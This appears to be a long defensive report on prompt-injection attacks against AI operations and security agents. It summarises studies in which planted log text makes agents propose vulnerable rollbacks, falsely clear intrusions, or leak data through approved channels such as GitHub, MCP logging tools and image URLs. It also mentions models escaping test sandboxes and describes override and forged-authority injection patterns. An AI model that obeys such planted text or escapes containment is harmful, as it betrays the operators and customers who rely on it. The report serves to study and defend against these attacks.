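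The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: adding an untrusted software source, returning a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers tested 36 combinations five times each on fresh virtual machines, for 180 trials. An alert fired after more than 100 web errors within 60 seconds, and the agent then had up to 35 steps to submit a solution.

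A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. The average success rate was 90%.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent framework | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Vulnerable version 93%, untrusted software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

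The attack failed more often against the newer model, but the more elaborate framework made little difference on average. The attack succeeded in 82.2% of trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most robust pairing. That pairing did best on the hotel site, where it accepted the false diagnosis in 9 of 15 trials.

The test agents could run system commands, whereas the hypothetical shop's agent can only restart, scale or roll back services. It could not add a software source or edit a security setting, so least privilege would rule out two of the three harmful repairs. The third, returning to a vulnerable version, had the highest success rate. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that it worked best because it looks most like a normal repair.

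The attack worked with different kinds of alerts and without one. When the most robust pairing inspected the three applications on a schedule, with no alert, it accepted the false diagnosis in 11 of 15 trials. In the extended version of their paper, Pasquini and colleagues also triggered the social network's agent with more than 30 failed logins in a minute, and all 10 attacks succeeded.

### Why some attacks failed

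The hotel site was hardest to attack because an outsider could place text only in its traces, which recorded just the web address of each request. Spaces and many punctuation marks become codes in a web address, so the outsider's explanation reached the agent badly distorted, and the agent often ignored it.

On the online shop, the planted text often never reached the agent. Only 5.5% of the attacker's requests there produced a tainted entry, compared with about 22% on the hotel site and 75% on the social network. The shop also produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, and an agent could finish its investigation without opening a tainted entry. The attack still worked more often on the shop than on the hotel site, so a few readable entries seem to help an attacker more than many garbled ones.

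In other runs the attack failed because the agent recognised it. Planted entries tend to look wrong, because a username field contains a paragraph about server versions. GPT-4.1 noticed this more often than GPT-4o. The paper's breakdown counts 20 failed runs, although a 90% success rate over 180 trials implies 18.

### Limits of the study and tests on newer models

The 90% figure measures proposed repairs, not successful takeovers. An engineer might have rejected some of the proposals, and to take over a system, the attacker still needed the repair to take effect and then had to exploit it.

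The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a judge that was wrong 14% of the time would pass the check about once in 20 tries. However, comparing two repairs is fairly easy, and a few mistaken verdicts would not change the overall finding.

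The study also assumed that the defender did not know about the attack. When the researchers added AIOpsShield, their own tool for removing visitors' text from telemetry, none of the attacks succeeded.

The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from August 2024 and April 2025. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, so models from 2026 may well resist more often, but no published study appears to have repeated the 180 trials with them. Bilal and colleagues describe AIOpsDoom as a direct test of telemetry manipulation and note that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents. In November 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* still cited the experiment as its example of misleading telemetry.

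In *LogJack*, the nearest test of newer models, Shah (2026) placed false fixes in cloud logs and measured how often models ran the planted command word for word. The rate ranged from 0% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, but these rates cover only copied commands, and an agent can adopt a false diagnosis without copying anything.

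Even a much lower success rate could leave a serious risk, because attackers can repeat an attempt with little effort. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, and each one would give the defender another chance to notice the attack.

### A real fault and a false explanation together

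The three applications in the main experiment had no faults for the agent to find. The attacker's own requests caused the errors. In a real outage, the agent would also have evidence of the true cause to weigh against the planted story.

Suppose the shop's new checkout release is wasting memory, as in the earlier example, and customers can see that the site is slow. An attacker notices and plants an explanation that blames the password service and recommends rolling it back to an older release. The attacker can't change the memory readings or the release history. An agent that checks both should doubt the planted explanation, because a fault in the password service wouldn't explain why checkout's memory use began to climb a minute after the new checkout release.

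That protection depends on the agent being good at diagnosing real faults. Pasquini and colleagues ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks involving real faults and no attacker, three times each, and it succeeded in half of the 36 runs. Of the 9 runs for each type of task, it succeeded in 8 at detecting that something was wrong, 6 at finding the faulty component, 4 at repairing the fault and none at diagnosing it. The sample is small and covers only one agent with one model, but an agent that can't work out the true cause of a fault has little basis for rejecting a false explanation.

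Real faults are hard to diagnose partly because they spread. *EviRCA* (2026) explains that one fault leaves traces on many components, so the evidence may not show which component is the source. In one example from *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a disk fault on a database machine showed up only as slow responses elsewhere. The diagnosis agent blamed an advertising service whose readings were always noisy and never looked at the database machines. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found that another agent often left files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found.

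These habits help an attacker, who can supply a conspicuous early clue, but the effect depends on where the clue is planted. An agent that reads metrics first and stops at the first anomaly may never open the log that contains the planted text. It would be more exposed to an attacker who creates a misleading spike in the metrics.

A real fault also gives the attacker less control over what happens after the repair. When the attacker's requests cause the errors, the attacker can stop sending them as soon as the agent rolls the password service back to an old release, so the repair seems to have worked. When checkout really is short of memory, it stays slow after the password rollback, which is strong evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. But if the agent then rolls back checkout too, the outage ends, and the vulnerable password release stays in place unless someone reviews the first rollback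 separately.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents choose the planted cause when an application has a genuine fault. Two studies of intrusions come close to measuring this. In one of them, Barnes's simulated break-ins, the attack was real and some of the evidence was planted. Planted text that fit the context steered each model in at most a quarter of cases. That is much lower than 90%, but the models and the measure were different.

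The other study tested HunterAgent, a system that reconstructs an intruder's steps from several kinds of records. An attacker who knew how it worked added forged network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily total. According to *HunterAgent* (2026), precision, the share of the system's findings that were correct, fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, so the share of wrong findings almost doubled. The system still found nearly as many of the intruder's real steps as before, and unlike an agent that trusts a single log, it compared several sources of evidence.

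Bilal and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison between sources. They also suggest measuring how often an agent chooses the wrong repair when some of its signals are falsified. Running that test on systems with real faults would supply the missing figure.

### Blocking customers and disabling staff accounts

Some attackers want to trigger the defensive response itself. Suppose the shop also lets its agent block network addresses and disable staff accounts. These are normal ways to stop an intruder, but they can also lock out people who need access.

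Accurate evidence can also lead to a harmful repair. Many customers can share one public address when they connect through the same office or mobile network. If an attacker on that network sends hostile requests to the shop, the agent correctly traces the attack to that address. But if 400 customers, including the attacker, are using the address, blocking it also shuts out the other 399.

Accounts are vulnerable in a similar way. If the agent disables a staff account after 10 failed logins, someone who knows the usernames of all 30 engineers can disable every account with 300 wrong passwords. Simple lockout rules have long had this weakness. An agent could avoid the mistake by checking whether the engineers were also logging in successfully from their usual machines, but it could also do more harm than a simple rule, because it may have stronger responses available than a temporary lock.

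The language-model agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) watches a test network for signs of attack such as failed logins and port scans. It holds administrator credentials and can add firewall rules, change credentials and isolate machines. In the work of Pasquini and colleagues, even an agent that recognised an attack recommended limiting requests by address and reviewing the firewall rules to block the traffic. That advice is sensible, but an attacker who expects it can choose to attack from a shared network whose other users could also be blocked.

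*SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a defensive agent locks out legitimate users. Maintenance causes a clock to drift, so time-based one-time login codes stop working. The agent detects a burst of failed logins, misclassifies it as an attack using stolen passwords, and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The example involves no attacker, but an outsider could produce a similar burst by deliberately entering wrong codes.

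Automated defences have reportedly frozen legitimate users' accounts by mistake. *SoK* (2025) describes reports from December 2025 about the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent can operate other apps. Users asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale goods, and it tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds to improve their chances. Services including WeChat and Alipay treated the tapping as bot activity and froze numerous accounts. The services had correctly detected automation but mistook the users who had authorised it for attackers.

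A defensive action can also disrupt the defender's own monitoring. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), automated defenders could block a machine from communicating with other parts of a test network, but the block also stopped the machine's monitoring software from sending alerts. Disabling the compromised account was not a good alternative, because the simulated attacker mostly took over root, the account with full control of a machine, and removing root broke the machine.

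There is little evidence on how often attackers could provoke such responses from language-model agents. Pasquini and colleagues expect their technique to work in security operations centres but did not test it there. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) planted hostile text in security logs, but the model only analysed the logs and could not carry out a response. Barnes's agents could carry out responses and often acted against the wrong target, but those results include mistakes that no attacker provoked, so they don't show how many lockouts an attacker could cause on purpose.

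Part of this risk comes from letting text written by visitors determine the target. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the fields a cloud provider generates from those a client supplies, and using only the provider's fields to decide what to investigate next. The same rule, applied to blocking, would stop an attacker from getting an address blocked by writing it in a username. It wouldn't protect the 400 customers on the shared network, because the hostile requests did come from their address.

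A milder response helps those customers more. The remedies in *SecODD* include slowing requests, requiring an extra login check and blocking only a particular source. *SecODD* would also require two people to approve any organisation-wide change to credentials. If the shop required an extra check for logins from the shared address, most of the 399 other customers could still buy something, while an attacker guessing passwords would face another obstacle.

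## Attacks the agent reports as harmless

AIOpsDoom succeeds only if the agent makes a harmful repair. An intruder who just wants to remain unnoticed needs only a false all-clear, which is a report from the agent that nothing is wrong. The agent may label an intrusion benign, leave it out of a summary, or advise that no action is necessary.

Suppose a visitor tests the shop's search box for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into an input field. The visitor also puts a note in the browser string, signed as the security team and approving the traffic. The log line then contains both the evidence of the attack and a reason to ignore it.

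### No forbidden action to block

Permissions and sandboxes work by refusing requests. An agent that gives a false all-clear has read a log and written a report, as it was supposed to, so there is no request to refuse. The harm comes from failing to block the attacker, reset passwords or investigate.

*The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) demonstrated this limit of access control on an agent that examines computers after a suspected break-in. The agent collected evidence through Velociraptor, a tool for querying many machines remotely. When the agent had administrator rights, text planted on a compromised machine could lead it to run the attacker's commands. A narrower investigator role prevented this, but it did not stop the agent from reporting a malicious scheduled task as harmless or a legitimate one as malicious.

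A false all-clear is also harder to find afterwards than a bad repair. If the agent rolls back the password service, the rollback appears in the release history, whereas a dismissed intrusion may leave only a closed alert among thousands of others.

### 48 conditions on one small model

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang measured all three forms of the false all-clear. They gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini synthetic security logs and asked it to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each condition had 200 logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing. They added hostile text to one field of every malicious log, always a field that an outsider could write to, and compared four types of this text.

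- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from an administrator or security lead who has already cleared the entry.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log data and follows it with what looks like a finished verdict.
- Obfuscated text gives an order a prefix that makes it resemble encoded data.

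The study tested each attack without defences and against each of three defences. Structured prompting puts every field between tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. Input cleaning keeps the tags and adds a program that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Constrained output keeps the tags but not the cleaning, and forces the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three ready-made sentences of advice. Four attacks, three tasks and four levels of defence, including none, make 48 conditions.

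An attack succeeded if the model labelled the log benign, wrote a summary that hid or dismissed the attack, or advised against acting. The table shows the two attacks that worked well. The last column gives the average over all four attacks and all three tasks.

| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: forged structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: forged structure | Advice: false authority | Advice: forged structure | Average, all attacks |
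|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompting | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Input cleaning | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign under any defence, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Obfuscated text failed in every test, but the researchers had not encoded it, so this result is weak evidence about attacks that use encoding.

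The averages overstate how well the defences would work against an informed attacker, who would avoid the two methods that rarely succeed. The average success rate for false authority and forged structure alone was 50.5% without defences and 23.5% under constrained output.

The model may have reported attacks as harmless because it was bad at spotting them, not because the hostile text swayed it. The experiment didn't test this directly, since it had no condition with malicious logs without hostile text. The conditions with obfuscated text are a rough substitute. None of those 12 conditions produced a false all-clear, so the model could evidently recognise these attacks when the added text didn't sway it.

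Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier published results, to see whether it could stand in for the real model. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs when the model had no defences, but they suppressed none in the real model. A company that tested its log analyst only with the best-known injection phrases would have underestimated the risk, and passed a system that a forged note from an administrator could fool two times in three.

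### A wrong label and a misleading summary

A program can easily count how often the model chooses the label "benign", because each label is a single judgement. Writing a summary involves many smaller choices about what to mention, how serious to make it sound and what to recommend, and any of these can hide an attack.

Without defences, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries, yet the researchers counted an explicit benign label in none of them. The summaries left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that checked only for the label "benign" would have missed nearly all the successful attacks on summaries.

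A slightly better monitor might catch some of them. The paper's example of a corrupted summary describes the log entry as routine traffic that "has been classified as benign", so the count of explicit labels seems to have excluded uses of "benign" in ordinary prose. Searching for the word anywhere would flag that summary but would not help with one that never mentions the attack.

A summary can also flag an attack but get its details wrong. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a security consultant put instructions into the browser string of a web request and into the usernames of failed logins. The models then reported the wrong source address. In the Windows example, the summary also wrongly placed the failed login on a payroll computer and recommended investigating the false address. An analyst who followed that advice would investigate the wrong machine while the attacker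 continued elsewhere.

These were single demonstrations on three unnamed models with a short generic prompt, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They also show that an attacker may have plenty of room to write. The consultant had expected Windows to limit usernames to 20 characters, but the event log recorded 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* reports that Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

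This kind of distortion is easier to check for than an omission. Windows records the source address in a separate field, so an ordinary program could compare that field with the address in the summary. No such comparison can show whether the summary gives an event the importance it deserves.

### Why constrained output did worse against false authority

Constrained output had the lowest average attack success rate, but input cleaning worked better when the model had to label logs that contained false claims of authority. That attack succeeded 33% of the time under constrained output and 22% under input cleaning.

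Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to when each defence acts. Cleaning removes or damages some of the forged titles before the model reads them. Constrained output acts after the model has read the claim and given it weight. It can prevent the model from writing a misleading paragraph, but the model can still choose "benign", which is one of the allowed labels.

That can't be the whole explanation, because structured prompting alone held the attack to 15%. Constrained output uses the same structured prompt, so restricting the answer appears to have made the labels worse. Perhaps some hedged answers became "benign" when the program forced them into a fixed list, but the experiment did not test this.

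The comparison with cleaning is also uncertain. The researchers put the margin of error at roughly seven to nine percentage points for each of the main rates, so an 11-point gap could partly be chance. For summaries, constrained output did better than cleaning against the same attack (24% versus 35%), and for advice the two were almost equal. Constrained output may still be useful to an operator, but an answer in the correct format may still rest on a claim from an unknown source.

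### Tests on other models and in working products

The exact rates apply to one small model that was already old in 2026. The logs were synthetic, and the model had no tools to check whether an administrator had really approved anything. A capable agent might check the claim and reject it, but it might also read more hostile text during a longer investigation. The tables cover only malicious logs, so they don't show whether the defences caused more false alarms on the harmless ones.

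Nakajima tested four newer models in a tool-using agent. In the test scenario, the attacker had already taken over a Windows machine and created a scheduled task. The task's text imitated the end of the tool's output, then instructed the agent to report that it had found no threat. Nakajima ran each model 50 times with each of four versions of the analyst's request. The table gives the attack success rates.

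| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a fixed answer format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The wording of a request, which few analysts would think of as a security setting, changed the result for Qwen3-235B from no successes to near-certain success. Nakajima credits the fixed format, which limits how far the model can depart from its task. But the fixed-format request also included more detailed steps and a sample answer with the verdict already set to "suspicious", either of which could have made the agent warier. The test therefore supports giving an agent a precise task, but it doesn't show that a fixed format is enough on its own, and the results for gpt-4o-mini suggest that it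 isn't.

All four of these models date from 2025. Evidence on the strongest recent models is thin, partly because studies measure other things. Shah tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but counted only executed commands, not dismissed attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on security investigations and found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better than older models. The benchmark includes 135 alerts, some real and some false, but is built on the assumption that the evidence is intact. Models that are better at triaging intact evidence may also be better at noticing falsified evidence, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

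The number of logs a model reads at once may matter as much as which model it is. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a search program selected log excerpts and five small open models summarised them. The attacker tried to get a false contact address into the summary, not to hide an intrusion. With 10 logs, one of them hostile, this worked in 60.4% of runs. With 50 logs it never worked, although the hostile log reached the model every time. Pandey and Bhujang had the model process each log separately, so their rates may be too high for summaries of large batches. Those rates are more relevant to an analyst who has narrowed an investigation to a few suspicious records.

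With 100 logs and one hostile entry, the search program never selected that entry. Emerging Evaluations Project rightly does not count this as resistance by the model. When the risk is a false all-clear, the omission could even be a failure, because the model can't warn in its summary about a request it never received.

No published study appears to report how often a security product in normal use wrongly labels an attack harmless. Nakajima cites a report by the security company Sygnia that comments in a script written in PowerShell, a Windows command language, manipulated the AI summaries shown to analysts. Nakajima gives no success rate.

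Attackers are nonetheless trying to mislead AI analysis tools. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac backdoor containing 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations. The messages are meant to make an AI tool abandon or cut short its analysis of the file, but SentinelLABS did not measure whether they work. An abandoned analysis becomes a false all-clear only if the surrounding system treats a file with no findings as clean. A Windows sample that Check Point found in 2025 was more direct and contained an instruction to report that no malware had been detected.

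### When detection rules still raise the alert

Much of this risk is smaller in practice because most security operations centres don't rely on a language model to notice attacks. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe intrusion detection systems that compare traffic with known attack signatures, and other tools that apply fixed thresholds and rules. A rule that recognises SQL injection will match the visitor's request whether or not the browser string contains a note from a supposed administrator. The alert still appears, even if the agent adds a comment wrongly calling the request harmless.

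This protection works as long as an analyst sees the alert and judges it independently. But triage is meant to remove false alarms so that analysts don't have to read them. If the agent can close alerts, it can close one before an analyst sees it, even though the rule fired.

Automated triage can close most alerts without human review. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, examined about 73,000 alerts that employees' AI tools had triggered at customers of Intezer, which sells automated triage. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the alerts without an analyst seeing them, escalated 5.4% to a person, and flagged the rest for follow-up. It had judged only 79.8% benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, or nearly 1,400, that it had judged suspicious or malicious.

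These are a vendor's own figures, and AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of all the alerts Intezer reviewed, so the shares may not hold for other kinds of alert. They are also not evidence of successful deception. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, often because a developer's coding agent had done something that resembled an intrusion, so closing most of them was sensible. But an attacker could exploit this pattern by planting a harmless explanation that is usually true, which would give a triage agent good statistical grounds for accepting it.

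An agent that only ranks alerts can also hide an attack, without closing any alerts. Suppose the shop receives 500 alerts a day and its analysts have time for the top 100. If a false explanation moves an alert from 20th place to 300th, the alert stays open with its original text intact, but nobody reads it, and an audit of closed alerts would miss it.

The operator can restore the protection by taking away the agent's permission to close alerts. Least privilege does help here, but it creates much more work for analysts. In Intezer's case, they would have had to read almost 60,000 alerts on top of the roughly 4,000 that the system escalated. The operator could reduce that work by letting the agent close most alerts but sending those from certain rules to a person, whatever the agent concludes.

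Choosing those rules by severity may not work well. Fishbein found that 55% of all alerts with a critical verdict came from one detection at one customer, triggered by a coding agent setting up its working environment. Forcing analysts to read all of those alerts would waste their time and teach them to dismiss the category. A rule with few false alarms is a better candidate, even if its alerts have a lower severity.

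Habibzadeh and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers often evade rule-based detection, which is one reason companies want language models to read the logs. If the shop's agent is the only thing that could have detected an intruder, and it reports the activity as harmless, there is no independent alert for anyone to find.

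## Data leaving a sandbox through approved channels

Some attackers want to copy the data an agent can read, rather than cause a harmful repair or a false all-clear. Sandboxes are partly meant to prevent this by keeping a malicious script from reading other files on the machine or contacting servers that aren't on an approved list.

However, an agent with no connections at all could not find out why checkout was slow. Operators therefore leave openings in the sandbox:

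- Production interfaces let the agent query telemetry and restart, scale or roll back services.
- A code repository shows what changed in the latest release. Many companies keep theirs with an outside host such as GitHub.
- A ticket system holds the history of an incident, and suppliers or customers can sometimes read the tickets.
- A chat service carries the agent's findings to the on-call engineer.
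- A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every log line the model reads leaves the company.

A sandboxed agent can still disclose data through a destination that the policy allows. SC Media points out that a sandboxed agent with internet access can leak any secrets it needs for its work.

### What a copied log gives away

Logs often contain more sensitive data than anyone intended. Suppose a customer of the shop types her password into the username box by mistake, then logs in correctly:

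`14:06:40 login failed user="tulip-Harbour-92"`
`14:06:52 login succeeded user="m.okafor"`

Anyone who reads both lines can guess which password belongs to which account. Other entries may contain the secret code from a password-reset link, the internal address of a database that failed to respond, or the home address on an order that didn't go through. An agent that investigates all 20 services also gathers this material in one place.

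Operators can at least protect the agent's own passwords and keys. In what SC Media calls credential isolation, a separate program holds the key and adds it to requests after the agent has written them. Neither the model nor its provider reads the key. But credential isolation doesn't protect the password in the log above, which reached the telemetry before the agent started work.

### Internal repositories pushed to an outside account

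Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, showed in a test how data can leave a sandbox through an approved destination. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes the test, which was part of Mandiant's research for a report published in September 2026.

Mandiant's testers targeted a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the automated pipelines that build and release software. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal repositories and push them to the testers' account.

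The assistant's own permissions let it read the internal code, and the testers' token let it write to their repository, so the testers didn't need to steal a password. The domain rule worked as designed, but it could not distinguish the company's account from the testers' because both were on GitHub.

This was a single assessment, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Help Net Security doesn't say whether the testers wrote to the assistant directly. If they did, an outsider would first need a staff login or an indirect route, such as a ticket that the assistant reads.

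Real attackers go after the same material. Mandiant (2026) investigated a break-in at a software provider where an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, spread a worm across about 100 internal repositories and stole source code. The theft relied on a malicious software package, so it is evidence of what attackers want, but not of how often they use approved channels.

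### A logging tool as the exit

An operator can also unknowingly approve an attacker's channel by connecting the agent to a tool from an outside supplier. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a written description that the model reads. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs an MCP tool server and persuades someone to enable it.

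The server offers an ordinary tool and a logging tool, which saves whatever the agent sends to it. The ordinary tool's description includes an instruction for the model to record its work with the logging tool before answering. The agent does the user's task, then makes one extra call before giving the user a normal answer. That call sends the attacker the user's question, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's answer.

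The researchers tested four models on 555 tasks across five legitimate servers, including GitHub and PayPal. In two of the 20 model-server pairs, the model never made a valid tool call. In the other 18, the attack succeeded between 62.6% and 100% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the extra call followed the last legitimate one. Between 77% and 96% of the fields sent in the extra calls were accurate.

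Task completion changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations, so an operator who checked only whether the agent finished its work would usually have noticed nothing. One exception was GPT-5 on GitHub tasks, where it made the extra call every time but its completion rate fell from 72.1% to 50.6%.

The wording of the description mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, a bare direction to use the logging tool worked at most 12.4% of the time. The best description worked 66.8% of the time. It also specified when to log, gave an official-sounding reason and insisted that the step was mandatory.

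Screening tool descriptions did not solve the problem. One detector missed all 100 malicious descriptions. Another caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, probably because legitimate descriptions also tell a model when and how to use a tool. Hu and colleagues suggest checking each tool call, for example by requiring separate approval before data from one server goes to another, but they did not test this.

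The researchers also reproduced the attack in two working products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried one configuration of each, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

This attack requires a malicious or compromised supplier, an agent that reads the supplier's tool descriptions, and a policy that allows the logging call without separate approval, so a visitor to the shop could not carry it out by writing in the logs. A malicious or compromised supplier is plausible. Mandiant reports that in February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal found malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw that were disguised as useful automation packages. An incident response agent may be an especially easy target because operators expect it to keep a record of its work.

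### Requests that another computer sends

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then load the image automatically, sending the data out without a click.

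Microsoft's software allowed images only from approved domains. One of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the service could relay the data to the attacker.

Aim Security, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

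EchoLeak was only partly a residual risk. Copilot's filter for removing outside links was faulty, because it missed one way of writing them. The domain rule worked as intended, but the data still got out through an approved domain.

With a hosted agent, the request may not pass through the customer's network. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email could lead the tool to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The request came from the provider's computers, so the customer's monitoring might not record it. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025. A company that uses a hosted incident response agent therefore needs outbound requests to be limited and logged on the provider's side as well as its own.

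### Isolation that fails

Other leaks happen because the isolation is faulty. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) describes a test in which testers put hostile web code into a customer's chatbot. The chatbot handled the code safely in conversation. But when the testers asked for a summary of the application's log, the system loaded the raw code into a browser running on the server, which gave the testers access to other cloud resources. In another test, a flaw in an agent's tool exposed the key used to read service tickets.

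Engineers can fix both flaws without changing the agent's purpose, so neither is a residual risk. According to *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026), defects in testing environments also explain the 2026 cases in which AI models under test at several developers reached real systems.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them breaks the attack, because the attacker needs untrusted content to deliver instructions, private data to steal, and external communication to get the data out.

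Meta's Agents Rule of Two extends the idea to other kinds of harm. It lets an agent have at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive access, and the ability to change things outside itself. Such changes include rollbacks as well as outgoing messages, so the two tests can give different results for the same agent.

| Version of the shop's agent | Has the full trifecta? | Meets the Rule of Two? |
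|---|---|---|
| Current version | Yes | No |
| Current version without outside connections | No | No, because it reads visitors' text and sensitive telemetry and can change services |
| Read-only, with outside connections | Yes | No |
| Read-only, without outside connections | No | Yes |
| Current version with all untrusted text removed | No | Yes |

A read-only agent therefore meets the Rule of Two only if it also has no way to send data out. Connecting a new tool, such as a supplier's MCP server, can add both untrusted text and an outside connection, as in Log-To-Leak. That single change could give the full trifecta to an agent that previously read only trusted internal data.

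### What the shop's agent could give up

An incident response agent could handle many outages without one of these capabilities, reading visitors' text. In the 14:10 slowdown, memory readings and the release history are enough to identify the faulty release. But if checkout crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the agent needs to see what the customer typed. It also can't investigate an attempted break-in without reading what the intruder sent.

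It is easier to reduce the private data that reaches the model than to remove all of it. In their guidance on agent security, Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend filtering query results before the model receives them, as Help Net Security reports. The shop could replace each customer's name with a code, so that the agent could still tell when two errors involved the same person. But the filter would probably miss a password typed into the username box, because it would look like an unusual username. The agent also needs some sensitive details to make a repair, such as the name of the database that has stopped responding.

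Outside communication is usually the easiest capability to give up. The shop could run a model on its own computers, save the agent's reports on an internal page, and have a separate program send the on-call engineer a fixed message with the incident number. The page would have to block images and other content from outside addresses, or it could leak data as Copilot did. The agent could no longer do things like check a supplier's status page or open a ticket with the card company, but an engineer could do them instead.

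This would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but it would not prevent a harmful rollback. An engineer could also still paste a password from the agent's report into a supplier's ticket.

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving any single component all three parts of the trifecta. The shop could have one agent read the logs and another contact suppliers. This works only if the first agent passes on only a few fixed fields, such as the service name and the time of the fault. A written summary can carry both private data and the attacker's instructions to the agent with the outside connection.

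SC Media warns that companies have abandoned trial projects because heavy restrictions made the agents useless. That is a reason to check which outside connections each task needs, but a weak argument for giving every agent all of them. Diagnosing a memory problem, for example, doesn't require permission to write to a public code host.

### Allow-lists by domain, account and data label

If the agent keeps some outside connections, the operator can restrict them with an allow-list, which blocks everything not on it. A domain list specifies which sites the agent may contact, and an account list specifies whose accounts it may use on those sites. A label rule restricts data based on its label, for example by preventing anything marked confidential from leaving the company.

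The table shows how all three apply to transfers from the shop, assuming that the code host and the ticket system are approved, the account list contains only the shop's own accounts, and the customer's address is labeled confidential but the mistyped password isn't.

| Data and destination | Domain list | Account list | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's address to the attacker's server | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
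| Customer's address to the attacker's account on the code host | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Customer's address to a public ticket in the shop's account | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Mistyped password to the attacker's server | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Mistyped password to a public ticket in the shop's account | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Lists of approved domains are the simplest to run, but they fail when an approved site hosts accounts for anyone, as in the Mandiant case, or relays requests elsewhere, as in EchoLeak.

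An account list that allowed only the company's own GitHub account would have stopped the transfer in the Mandiant case. Such a list is harder to enforce than a domain list, because the account name and access token usually travel inside an encrypted connection, where a network filter that checks only domain names can't read them. SC Media describes a stricter arrangement called a sealed tool, in which the agent chooses a tool and its parameters while a separate program holds the key and builds the request. With a sealed tool, the assistant in the Mandiant case could not have used the testers' token. SC Media found no project that provided the whole arrangement.

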